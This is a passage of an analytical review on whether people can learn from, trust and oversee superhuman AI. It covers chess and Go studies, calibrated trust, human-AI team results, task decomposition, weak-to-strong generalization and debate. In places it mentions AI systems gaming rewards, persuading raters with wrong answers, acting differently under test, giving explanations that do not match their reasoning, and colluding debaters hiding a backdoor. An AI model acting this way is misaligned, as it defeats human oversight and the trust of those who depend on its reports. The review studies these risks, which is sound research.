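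The study is small, as the researchers acknowledge, and it had no comparison group that took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's lines. They also acknowledge that the exercise may have primed players to look for odd moves in general, although players at this level do that anyway. The filtering matters more for premise 3. The team tested only concepts that a weaker network had already learned, so the results show that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, but not how much. The 97.6% figure doesn't show how much either, because many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar ideas or ideas that fit only a single position.

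The researchers also could not say exactly what the puzzles for a given concept have in common, and the grandmasters saw no labels. If the grandmasters learned the concepts, they learned them from examples, and neither they nor the researchers could put those concepts into words.

AlphaZero may have been easier for humans to learn from than its strength suggests. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read off from its network, although it had trained without human games, so it already had much in common with human players. But its ability to calculate can't be taught, and grandmasters who absorb its ideas will still lose to it.

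### Go after AlphaGo

The chess study tested a few people under controlled conditions. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) instead examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021.

They measured quality with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. For each move, they took the player's chance of winning after KataGo's preferred move, subtracted the chance after the move the player chose, and subtracted the difference from 100. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where earlier work suggested that learning from AI was concentrated.

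The quality of Go players' moves was fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and strong Go programs appeared the following year. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first move to do so was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse, even though the other moves had improved by about 0.60 points.

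Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorized the programs' recommendations. The improvement remained when they discarded the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, although this test does not rule out players memorizing the program's second choice. It also appeared in moves made right after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations, where a memorized sequence would run out. The most convincing evidence is that moves 21 to 50 improved too. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before, so players are unlikely to have memorized the answers.

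Some copying surely happened too. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) point to a steep rise since 2017 in how often human players choose the same move as a strong program, and suggest that people copy AI solutions and pass them on. Most people learn a game by memorizing some moves and understanding others, so the two accounts are broadly compatible.

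A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that helps rule them out. Korean Go players doing army service had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

The effect was smaller or absent elsewhere. Bilalić and colleagues studied 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found steady improvement over four decades, with no distinct jump from the recent neural-network engines. That may be because chess players already had engines stronger than themselves by the early 2000s, so the newer ones were less of a shock. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had disturbed the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly.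 His analysis centres on the very first moves, so it doesn't contradict Shin's result about later moves, but it counts against the idea that AlphaGo transformed every part of the game.

### How far games generalize

These studies refute the simplest version of premise 3, which is that people can't learn from work they couldn't have produced. They provide less evidence about premise 3 as Aschenbrenner means it.

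Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a player who tries an idea from AlphaZero can tell after enough games whether it was any good. Schut and her colleagues chose chess partly because knowledge is far easier to validate there than in science or medicine. A doctor who adopts an AI's unfamiliar view of a disease may wait years to learn whether it is right, and other causes will make the results harder to interpret.

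Games also have experts who have spent their lives studying them. According to the study, the grandmasters were close enough to AlphaZero for a few examples to help, and the new concepts fell in what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. Most users of a superhuman system would not be the best in the world at anything, and a general superhuman system would work on problems far outside that zone even for the best experts.

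For safety, the most important difference is that AlphaZero had no incentive to mislead its students. The lines they studied came from its actual search. A language model's written explanation of its reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer, and this problem is separate from how clever the answer is.

Games provide good evidence that people can learn from narrow superhuman systems, at least where feedback is quick and human experts are strong. This evidence doesn't show how long people could keep up if the system kept improving. Bilalić and colleagues mention one study in which Go players' decisions stopped improving within two years, at about two percentage points above where they began.

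### Widening what people can follow

Several researchers propose ways to extend what people can understand. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and models need new shared words. In the chess study, Schut and her colleagues note that any description of a new concept in ordinary language will resemble concepts people already have, because the words already have meanings tied to those concepts. New words might avoid this problem. A new term can name something people recognize but can't yet define, much as doctors name a syndrome before they know its cause. But it will help only if people can learn when it applies. Names might not have made the two concepts on which the grandmasters got worse any easier to learn.

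Another proposal is to have the model teach its users. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the usual method, in which researchers open up a network and inspect it, from a conversation in which the model works out what its user does and doesn't understand and teaches accordingly. Kim and colleagues want people to learn superhuman concepts this way instead of falling further behind. The method closely resembles the human-to-AI direction of bidirectional alignment, and Kim (2025) gave a keynote at the ICLR workshop on that subject. But it depends on a cooperative teacher, and Kim and colleagues say it is less suited to high-stakes work with possibly deceptive models. It is also hard to evaluate, because the user's responses are part of the method, so results with one person may not predict results with another.

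A more ambitious idea is to treat alignment itself as translation. A human and an AI may have observed different things about a shared system, such as a power grid, and want different things from it. Neither can hand over its whole way of thinking, but they can exchange descriptions, extend their own models with what they learn, and look for a plan that both judge to be an improvement. After acting on the plan and observing the results, they repeat the exchange. On this view, people will have more to learn from AI than AI will from people, because AI systems will observe more and more of what people see and much that people don't. The idea fits bidirectional alignment well, but its advocates set aside bargaining power and manipulation to state it. With a superhuman partner, these are a large part of the problem, because the side that needs the translation can't easily tell whether it is accurate.

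*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design blueprint for AI in augmented and virtual reality, requires less of people. In one role, the Advisor, the system lays out the options in a decision, the consequences of each, and what a person would give up by choosing one over another. Piumsomboon's example is an emergency doctor who sees a branching tree of treatments with uncertainty bands and marks showing which estimates came from the AI and which from a physician. The doctor can notice that the tree leaves out an option, or weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, without understanding how the AI reached its survival estimate. In a second role, the Agentic Worker, the system proposes actions that a person approves and can reverse.

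Exposing a decision this way seems the most robust of the four proposals when people can't understand the AI, because it relies on judgments they can still make. It also makes them dependent on whoever draws the tree. If the system omits a branch the doctor has never heard of, she has no way to know it is missing.

Park would also require AI systems to state the most important claims in their consequential reasoning in a form that a machine can check. He admits that this wouldn't solve alignment, since a valid proof can start from false premises or answer a badly posed question. But where such checking is possible, people wouldn't have to judge a claim by how persuasive it sounds. Breaking a task into parts that people can judge, or having AI systems debate in front of them, serves a similar purpose for claims that no one can formalize.

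### What institutions lose when few people understand

All of these proposals assume that some people will still have enough expertise to use them. Park argues that the United States is letting that expertise decline. He calls a proof a product, which a machine can supply, and understanding a capacity, which exists only in trained people and the institutions that train them. He reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, and that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Congress rejected much deeper cuts to the federal science budget and kept it roughly flat, but by then the government had withdrawn more than $14 million in grants already promised to mathematics programmes.

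Park cares about this partly because checking tools need experts to build and read them. People had to translate centuries of mathematics into Lean's libraries, and the attempt to formalize the Erdős result failed where it needed mathematics that no one had yet translated. His second example is a small neural network that researchers trained a few years ago on modular arithmetic, the kind used for clock times. When they worked out how it got its answers, they found that it used Fourier analysis, which turns the additions into rotations around a circle. Park points out that they could decode the network only because they recognized Fourier analysis.

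Institutions also have to answer for their decisions. A court can't justify a verdict that no one understands, and an agency that acts on a model's recommendation needs someone who can ask what the model optimized and what evidence it left out. Park worries less about a dramatic encounter with superintelligence than about officials gradually getting used to decisions whose logic they can't examine. He grants that a community of mathematicians would not make humanity the equal of a superintelligence, but its members could still notice when a proof is incomplete or when somebody has formalized the wrong question.

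One could reply that people might reasonably rely on a system with a long record of being right, as they rely on much else they don't understand. Park also arguably documents the cuts to training better than their effects. The Erdős episode shows a healthy field, with nine experts ready to check a surprising result the day it appeared. The damage Park predicts would show up only later, when those experts retire and fewer people replace them.

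Professional Go players, by contrast, improved after machines overtook them, but they had a reason to keep practising, because people still play against one another and watch others play. Mathematics and programming have some of that appeal, but a university or a company could stop paying people to do what a machine does better. If enough of them do, premise 3 could become true in a field without further progress in AI, because the field would no longer have the people who could have checked the work.

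## Trusting a system whose reasoning one cannot follow

Most people trust antibiotics and tax software without being able to follow or check how they work, usually with good reason. Under premise 2, though, calibrated trust in an AI requires people who can follow its work or check it. If people can have equally good grounds for trusting a superhuman system, part of the human-to-AI direction still applies even where premise 3 is true.

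### How researchers define and measure calibrated trust

The concept of calibrated trust comes from research on machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Calibration is how closely that trust matches what the automation can do. Too much trust and too little both do damage. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

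Good trust is also specific, in Lee and See's terms, meaning that it differs between a system's functions and changes with conditions. For example, someone might let a language model fix their grammar but look up every court case it cites.

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behavior. Pilots may trust an autopilot and still have no time to engage it. Researchers mostly measure reliance because it is easier to observe. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe the usual test, in which researchers change how trustworthy an AI is and see whether people's reliance changes with it. If participants follow the AI's advice 90% of the time when it is 90% accurate, and just as often after the researchers lower its accuracy to 60%, their trust has failed to track the system's accuracy. Researchers can run this test only if they know the right answers.

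Lee and See think trust matters most when automation is too complex for people to understand completely, and they don't make understanding a condition of trust. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, come closer to premise 2, arguing that users who don't understand how a machine-learning system works have no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it. But the understanding they ask for is functional, meaning that users should know what the system can do, when it is likely to succeed and where it fails. Drivers can know that brakes work badly on ice without knowing any hydraulics. People could have the same kind of knowledge about a superhuman system whose individual answers they can't follow, provided that somebody has seen it fail and recognized the failure.

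### What calibration takes for granted

Benk and Sokol doubt that calibrated trust is the right goal for many of the decisions people now make with AI. They imagine a hiker at a foggy fork in the trail with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips in the rain and injures their head. The hiker's trust was calibrated, because the recommendation was trustworthy, but this doesn't settle whether the decision was good.

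They argue that calibration requires a way to judge correctness, because it compares people's trust with how trustworthy the system really is. A map can show which path is shorter, but the hiker had no way to know beforehand which one would avoid an injury. Calibration also assumes a stable reference point, even though advice can change the beliefs and goals a person would use to assess it. And it assumes a fixed framing of the decision, in which the options, possible outcomes and aims are all known. Perhaps the hiker should have turned back, but a study that records only whether people follow the recommendation would miss this.

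Benk and Sokol don't discuss superhuman AI, so extending their argument to it is an inference. The inference is strongest on how correctness is judged. Medical studies without a test result often use expert consensus as the right answer. If an AI is better than those experts, such a study will count some of the AI's correct answers as errors and rate people who reject them as well calibrated. The framing is also likely to shift more with a general superhuman system, which could propose options that nobody had listed. AI that changes its users' preferences raises questions about values that go beyond trust.

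But the hiker's problem would arise even with a weak AI. Benk and Sokol distinguish small worlds, where people can list the possible states and outcomes, from large worlds, where they can't. A superhuman chess program works in a small world, and its advice has a clear standard of correctness. So their argument applies to ill-defined decisions generally, and superhuman ability makes matters worse mainly because experts can no longer judge the advice.

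They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. For other problems, they want people and AI to work together on the goals, the alternatives, how to decide, and the choice itself. This suits the human-to-AI direction, since a person who only accepts or rejects a recommendation contributes little. Their paper is short and conceptual, though, and reports no experiment. Someone who can't judge a superhuman system's answers might find its account of the alternatives just as hard to judge.

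### The novice and the expert

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem with trusting human experts. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that novices who don't know an expert's reasons for a claim can still have reason to think those reasons are good. For example, someone who can't read an X-ray can find out where the radiologist trained and how often she has been right.

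Goldman asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use. Everyone is a novice compared with a general superhuman system, including today's experts. The right-hand column below shows how his list applies to that situation, which he does not consider.

| Evidence | How it helps with human experts | What remains when no human expert can assess the AI |
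|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert answers objections that the other can't | People can watch an exchange, but few could tell a sound reply from a fluent one |
| Agreement | Other experts reach the same view partly on their own | Only other AI systems can agree, and they may share errors |
| Appraisals and credentials | Qualified people vouch for the expert | People can certify how a developer tested the system, but not its hardest work |
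| Interests and biases | The novice learns who stands to gain | The developer's interests remain visible, but the system's objectives may not |
| Track record | Past claims have turned out true | This works as before wherever outcomes come to light |

Goldman was cautious about judging experts by their arguments. He warns that quick, smooth replies may come from a skilled debater or a well-coached witness, and fluent text is what language models produce most easily. A novice does no better by judging the disputed question directly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, agrees with Goldman on this point, because experts' training gives them a large advantage.

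The value of agreement depends on independence. Write *X* and *Y* for the events that two advisers each endorse a claim *H*. By Bayes' rule, learning that both endorse it should multiply a novice's odds that *H* is true by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

Suppose each adviser endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The first adviser's endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 3. If the second adviser judges independently, a second endorsement multiplies the odds by 3 again, for a total of 9. If the second adviser merely repeats the first, the second endorsement leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman's example of such repetition is a guru with slavish followers.

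Copies of one AI model are rather like those followers, and separately developed models may be too, to some extent. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents carry out a review of experiments on human-AI collaboration, then had a model from a different family audit samples of the work. The auditing model agreed with 90% of the agents' decisions about which abstracts to keep. But the researchers warn that models from different families may make similar errors, and they checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. If the work were beyond any expert, people couldn't make such checks. They also couldn't measure how independent the models were, because that requires knowing when each of them is wrong.

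Track records hold up best, and Goldman thinks they may be the novice's best evidence in any case. Almost nobody in 2001 could predict whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. A novice who sees an astronomer get many such predictions right can infer that she has a method the novice lacks. People could verify a superhuman system's expertise the same way, without becoming experts themselves.

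Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Goldman developed in other work, goes further, holding that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. Philosophers have applied this idea to opaque computation, arguing that a scientist may be justified in believing a simulation's output because the simulation is reliable. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites similar philosophical work. According to that work, when a human-AI team outperforms both its members, this is evidence, open to revision, that their interaction is a reliable way of forming beliefs.

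If reliabilism is right, a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it, so users can be justified in believing a reliable AI even if they can't follow its reasoning. But they may still not know whether the AI is reliable. To calibrate their trust, they need evidence of its reliability on the kind of task at hand.

### When institutions do the calibrating

Lee and See observe that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of what they know about a particular engineer. A society could calibrate its trust in AI similarly, with auditors testing systems, professional bodies deciding which uses are acceptable, and everyone else trusting this oversight.

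Personal experience is a poor guide to a system's accuracy, even for users who would recognize every error. Someone who consults a system 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing no errors if it is 97% accurate, and a 12% chance if it is only 90% accurate. An auditor with 10,000 scored cases can easily tell the two systems apart.

Premise 2 doesn't require every user to be able to follow or check the AI's work, and the framework already includes auditing. Drug regulation is an encouraging precedent. Trials show whether patients get better, so regulators approve some drugs even though nobody fully understands how they work.

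The precedent works because people can see the patients' condition, but no institution can calibrate trust in advice whose errors are never discovered. Institutions also have interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Auditors paid by an AI developer could similarly favour the developer. A society that relies on a few auditors would also be very vulnerable to the decline in expertise that Park describes.

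### A critic who lowers the score

Suppose auditors find that an AI is right in 97 of 100 cases, each a choice between two options. A person reviews its answers and overrides 10 of them. Two were real errors, which she corrects. The other eight were right, and with only two options, overriding a right answer makes it wrong. The score becomes

$$97 + 2 - 8 = 91$$

She would have done better to leave every answer alone.

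Suppose an AI answers 97 of 100 cases correctly, and a reviewer overrides 10 of its answers. She corrects two of its three errors but replaces eight right answers with wrong ones, so the score falls to 91. She does better than chance, since overriding 10 cases at random would have lowered the score to about 88. But errors are so rare that even a reviewer who is good at spotting them will mostly raise false alarms. She overrides two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers and about 8% of its right ones. With a weaker AI that is 80% accurate, the same rates would raise the score to about 87. Once the AI's accuracy passes about 89%, her overrides lower the score. This assumes that she would spot the same share of a better system's errors, which is generous because the remaining errors are probably harder to see.

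When there are two options, overriding the AI helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. Campagner and his co-authors call this condition Human Correction. They prove that if the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always keeps an answer the two agree on, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when the condition holds.

Until her overrides meet that standard, the reviewer's best policy is to defer. Her trust would then match the system's overall accuracy, but she would have achieved this calibration by giving up critique, which the framework groups with calibrated trust.

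The case for deferring depends on all errors being equally bad. If each question were whether to shut down a reactor, and missing a real fault were twenty times as bad as a needless shutdown, then finding two faults would be well worth eight needless shutdowns. The case also depends on overriding being her only option. She could instead send her 10 doubtful cases for a slower and more reliable check, which would raise the score to 99 if it got them all right. That would give her a useful role again, but the check would have to be more reliable than the AI, and under premise 3 people won't have such a check for superhuman work.

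### Experiments with human-AI teams

Experiments with much weaker AI show a similar pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations so that researchers can compare different tasks. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

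People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, and illustrate this with hotel reviews and bird photographs, two tasks from a single study. The other rows below come from the seven clinical studies that Campagner and his colleagues analysed, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then settled on a final one.

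| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Reading heartbeat traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Diagnosing colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Finding spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |

The combination beat both the clinicians and the AI in three of the seven clinical studies. In the four where it did not, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and most of their overrides were wrong. Campagner and his co-authors call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, but their own counts show that these clinicians, like the reviewer in the worked example, lost accuracy mainly by overriding too much. In the knee study, clinicians stuck to a wrong diagnosis against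 correct advice 238 times and gave up a right one for wrong advice only 21 times. The other three studies in this group show the same imbalance.

The 2024 meta-analysis is now dated. It covers mostly non-generative systems and, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022–23. The newer review, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of 26 October 2026. Vaccaro and her colleagues again found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results and shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Teams did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, which suggests that people may contribute more by doing part of the task than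 by reviewing finished answers. But that analysis was exploratory and doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

People might also learn to judge better when to override an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the poor average result in the 2024 meta-analysis may come from experiments that gave participants little chance to learn. In many experiments, participants see the AI's choice but never learn whether it was right. Feedback could teach them when to trust the AI, but someone has to know the outcome to give that feedback.

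### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

All of these results, like any track record, depend on someone being able to score the answers. Premise 3 concerns work that people can't score. Suppose people can check 70% of a system's work, and it gets 97% of that right. If they know nothing about the remaining 30%, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 98%, and no amount of further testing on the checkable part would narrow that range much.

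There are reasons to expect a system to do worse on tasks nobody can check. Checkable tasks tend to have precise questions and quick answers, which also makes them the easiest to train on. On other tasks, training can reward mistakes that persuade human raters. Some systems may also behave differently when people test them.

People sometimes rely on a system's track record in cases they can't check, and they are often right to. They trust a calculator with numbers too long to multiply by hand because they know it applies the same procedure to long numbers as to short ones. Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust that help explain this: performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A track record is information about performance, so people also need to know something about process or purpose to extend it to a new kind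 of task. Lee and See also report that trust with only one basis can be fragile.

So premise 2 seems too strong as stated, but it is partly right. People can have calibrated trust in a system without following its answers or checking most of them. They do need a reason to think that whatever produced the good answers they checked also produces the ones they can't check, and this requires some understanding of the system, even if not of each answer.

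A random sample can sometimes provide that reason instead, because some work that seems uncheckable just takes a long time to check. Mathematicians could not soon check all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts thoroughly, but they could draw 20 at random and assign a full team to each. If all 20 held up, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of the collection was wrong. The sample would have to be random, since one that OpenAI picked might contain only its best work. Sampling works here only because mathematicians could check any of the manuscripts given enough time, so it would not help with work they could never check.

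## Overseeing AI on tasks people cannot judge unaided

Track records and random samples help only where somebody can eventually score the answers. For harder work, AI safety researchers want to give human judges help, usually from other AI systems. They call this scalable oversight. If it works, premise 3 is true only of people working alone. With good enough help, someone could check a superhuman system's work and might even come to understand part of it.

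### What the framework offers

Shen and colleagues list scalable oversight as one of five known alignment challenges. They write that as AI takes on harder tasks, people will find it slow or infeasible to ensure that every sub-step fits their values. For future research, besides the validation interfaces and group checks described earlier, they propose simulators in which people practise supervising AI, dashboards that alert people to odd behaviour, and monitoring software that learns how an AI normally behaves and flags deviations. On the AI's side, they suggest modular designs, override protocols, and polygraph-like tests that compare a model's behaviour with its internal activity.

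Nearly all of this is a research agenda. Shen and her co-authors specify no algorithm for these tools and test none of them. That is normal in a literature review, but it means the framework has no method of its own for overseeing a superhuman system.

Some of the tools would also be less reliable with a superhuman system. Monitoring software that learns a system's normal behaviour detects unusual behaviour, which may not be wrong. It would have flagged AlphaGo's move 37, which was unusual but strong, and would miss small flaws that a system had always hidden in its code.

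Having more people check an answer helps only if they have some way of judging it better than chance. If eleven people each have a 60% chance of judging an answer correctly, and they judge independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds more plausible, the majority is right only about 37% of the time.

### Splitting a task into parts

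Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) presented a more specific proposal at the ICLR workshop on bidirectional alignment. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* starts from an objection to recursive reward modelling, in which a weaker, aligned AI helps with the feedback that trains a stronger one, which then helps to train the next. They argue that once the systems pass human ability, people are no longer involved, and the process cannot take account of later changes in human values. This is a little unfair to the method, since by their own description the weaker AI assists a user who gives the feedback. But the worry is reasonable for any version in which the assistants end up doing all of the judging.

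Mai and his co-authors propose an alternative that borrows from iterated amplification, where people break a hard task into smaller ones that weak AIs can solve. People may not be able to do this for very complex tasks, so in this version a superhuman "planner" breaks the task down instead.

1. People train a human-level AI on tasks they can judge, for example with RLHF. They repeat this regularly, so that it keeps up with their values.
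2. The planner takes a task too hard for people and splits it into subtasks.
3. The human-level AI solves each subtask and scores the solution.
4. The planner assembles the partial solutions into a complete one.
5. A rule-based verifier checks whether the complete solution is correct.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts the planner to earn a higher reward.

The reward for a task with *k* subtasks is

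$$R + \sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

where *R* is the verifier's verdict and each *r* is the human-level AI's score for one subtask. Taken literally, the formula pays the planner for padding. If every acceptable subtask earns 1, a plan with twelve trivial steps beats a plan with four substantial ones. Averaging the scores would fix that, and a second model could do the scoring in step 3, so that the human-level AI doesn't mark its own work. These are gaps in a sketch and don't count for much against the idea.

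### Fifteen bookings for one dinner

Mai and colleagues illustrate the larger difficulty themselves, with the example of an AI agent booking a restaurant to suit everyone in a group. The planner divides this into three subtasks, none of which anyone would object to: ask one diner for their favourite restaurants, find a restaurant that everybody likes, and book a table at a given restaurant.

A sensible program asks all the diners for their favourite restaurants, finds one they share and books it. A bad program books every restaurant a diner names before asking the next diner, and looks for the overlap only at the end. With five diners who name three favourites each, it makes 15 bookings. If they all share one favourite and no two of them share any other, they end up with five reservations at the restaurant where they eat and one unused reservation at each of ten others.

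These programs receive the same training signal. Suppose each acceptable subtask earns 1 point, and the verifier adds 1 if the group has a table at a restaurant everyone likes. Both programs then score 4. The verifier could subtract points for surplus bookings, but only if somebody had anticipated the problem.

The proposal therefore relies on what Mai and his co-authors call part-to-complete generalization, the hypothesis that if the solutions to the parts are aligned, the assembled solution will be too. They expect it to hold to some extent, because a capable planner may grasp the intention behind the scores for the parts and apply it to the whole. They also argue that gaming many independent constraints at once would be hard. This second argument seems weak, because the bad booking program satisfies every constraint on its parts.

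They report no experiments and say that how far the generalization extends is an empirical question. To measure it, they suggest "sandwiching", in which non-experts guide a system on tasks that experts can judge. The non-experts would give feedback only on the parts, and the experts would then grade the whole. This would be a good test, but it could not measure generalization on tasks beyond the level of human experts.

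They also propose three ways to make the hypothesis hold more often. The first is to restrict how the planner may combine parts. They note that a ban on loops inside loops would have prevented the bad booking program, but a planner could get the same result by collecting all 15 names in one loop and booking them in another. The second, which seems the most useful, is to keep subtasks about as hard as a human-level AI can handle, since very simple parts push the difficult decisions into the assembly, which no one judges. The third is to have the human-level AI judge a summary of the complete solution, which helps only if the summary mentions the surplus bookings.

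### What the algorithm takes for granted

The algorithm needs a verifier that can tell whether the complete solution is correct, yet its designers intend it for tasks whose complete solutions a human-level AI can't judge. A task can meet both conditions. A test suite may confirm that a program works when nobody can say whether it treats its users decently, and a proof checker can do something similar for mathematics. But a government that wanted a superhuman plan for its pension system would have no rule-based verifier. Without one, the planner would learn to produce parts that each look fine but would have no incentive to assemble them into a plan that works.

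The algorithm also needs a good stand-in for people. Mai and colleagues want to keep people in the loop, but the people in their algorithm never see a superhuman task. They teach the human-level AI on ordinary tasks, and it takes their place on the superhuman ones. People therefore supervise the planner only indirectly, but this is a real improvement on leaving them out, because a change in their values can still reach the planner through the stand-in.

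There is some evidence that AI systems can stand in accurately for human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared people judging COVID-19 claims with AI judges that imitated particular demographic profiles and beliefs. With the help of debates, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time and the people 70.1%. Accuracy about facts is not quite the right measure for the planner, though, because a stand-in that knows more than the people it imitates may check facts better than they do and still weigh fairness or privacy differently. People can test for this difference only by comparing its verdicts with their own on tasks they can judge.

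Mai and his co-authors also acknowledge that their method doesn't directly address inner alignment, which concerns the objectives the planner actually acquires. The method addresses outer alignment, which means giving the planner the right training signal. A planner that earns high scores throughout training could still have learned to pursue the scores themselves.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

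Part-to-complete generalization is modeled on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. Collin Burns and colleagues established the idea in experiments where a weaker AI supervised a stronger one, just as people would have to supervise a superhuman system.

A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can become more accurate than the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor labels examples with 70% accuracy, and the model would reach 90% if it trained on correct labels. If the model simply copies the supervisor, it will get 70%. But it may already have learned much of the task in earlier training, which would make the pattern shared by the correct labels easier to learn than the supervisor's scattered mistakes. If it reaches 82%, it has recovered 60% of the 20-point gap.

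Weak-to-strong generalization depends on the supervisor's mistakes being scattered. If the supervisor is always wrong about the same kind of case, the stronger model can learn the error as a pattern, and people's mistakes about superhuman work could well be of that sort. Mai and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding by Changho Shin and others that weak-to-strong generalization relies on training examples that contain both easy and hard patterns. Their own objection is that the supervisor must be able to give useful feedback on at least some examples. If people can't do that for a task, the stronger model has nothing to generalize from.

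### Whether judging is easier than producing

Debate starts from the idea that identifying or criticising a correct answer is easier than producing one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, call this a fundamental assumption of work on supervising stronger models.

The assumption that answers are easier to check than to produce is true of crosswords and of factoring large numbers. It is much less obviously true of Aschenbrenner's million lines of code, because certifying that a program has no backdoor means ruling one out everywhere. Confirming a particular backdoor is far easier once someone has pointed to it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method that uses this difference, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. If one debater falsely claims that the code is safe,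 the other can name a line and an input that triggers the flaw, so the judge has to check one line instead of a million. If the code is safe, the opponent has no flaw to point to.

Debate works here only if the flaw is in a specific place and the opponent can find it and is trying to win. Two debaters that cooperated could both leave the backdoor unmentioned. Some false arguments are also so long and complicated that neither debater can locate the error. In a plain debate the judge would get little help with these arguments, though Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues have designed a protocol to reduce the problem.

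### Debate with human judges

The best-known experiment with human judges is now mainly of historical interest. Khan and colleagues asked the judges questions about science-fiction stories, typically around 5,000 words long, that they had not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which had the text, argued for different answers over three rounds and could quote the story, with software checking the quotations. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge questioned it.

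| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who had the text scored 89% on such questions in earlier work, so the debates closed most of the gap. At least with AI judges, more persuasive debaters also made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. That is encouraging for debate, because AI systems will probably become more persuasive.

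But the debaters' advantage was that they had read the story. Any of the judges could have understood it in half an hour, and the verified quotations gave them facts they didn't have to take on trust. A superhuman system's advantage will not usually come from a document that people could read for themselves. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the debaters had no hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

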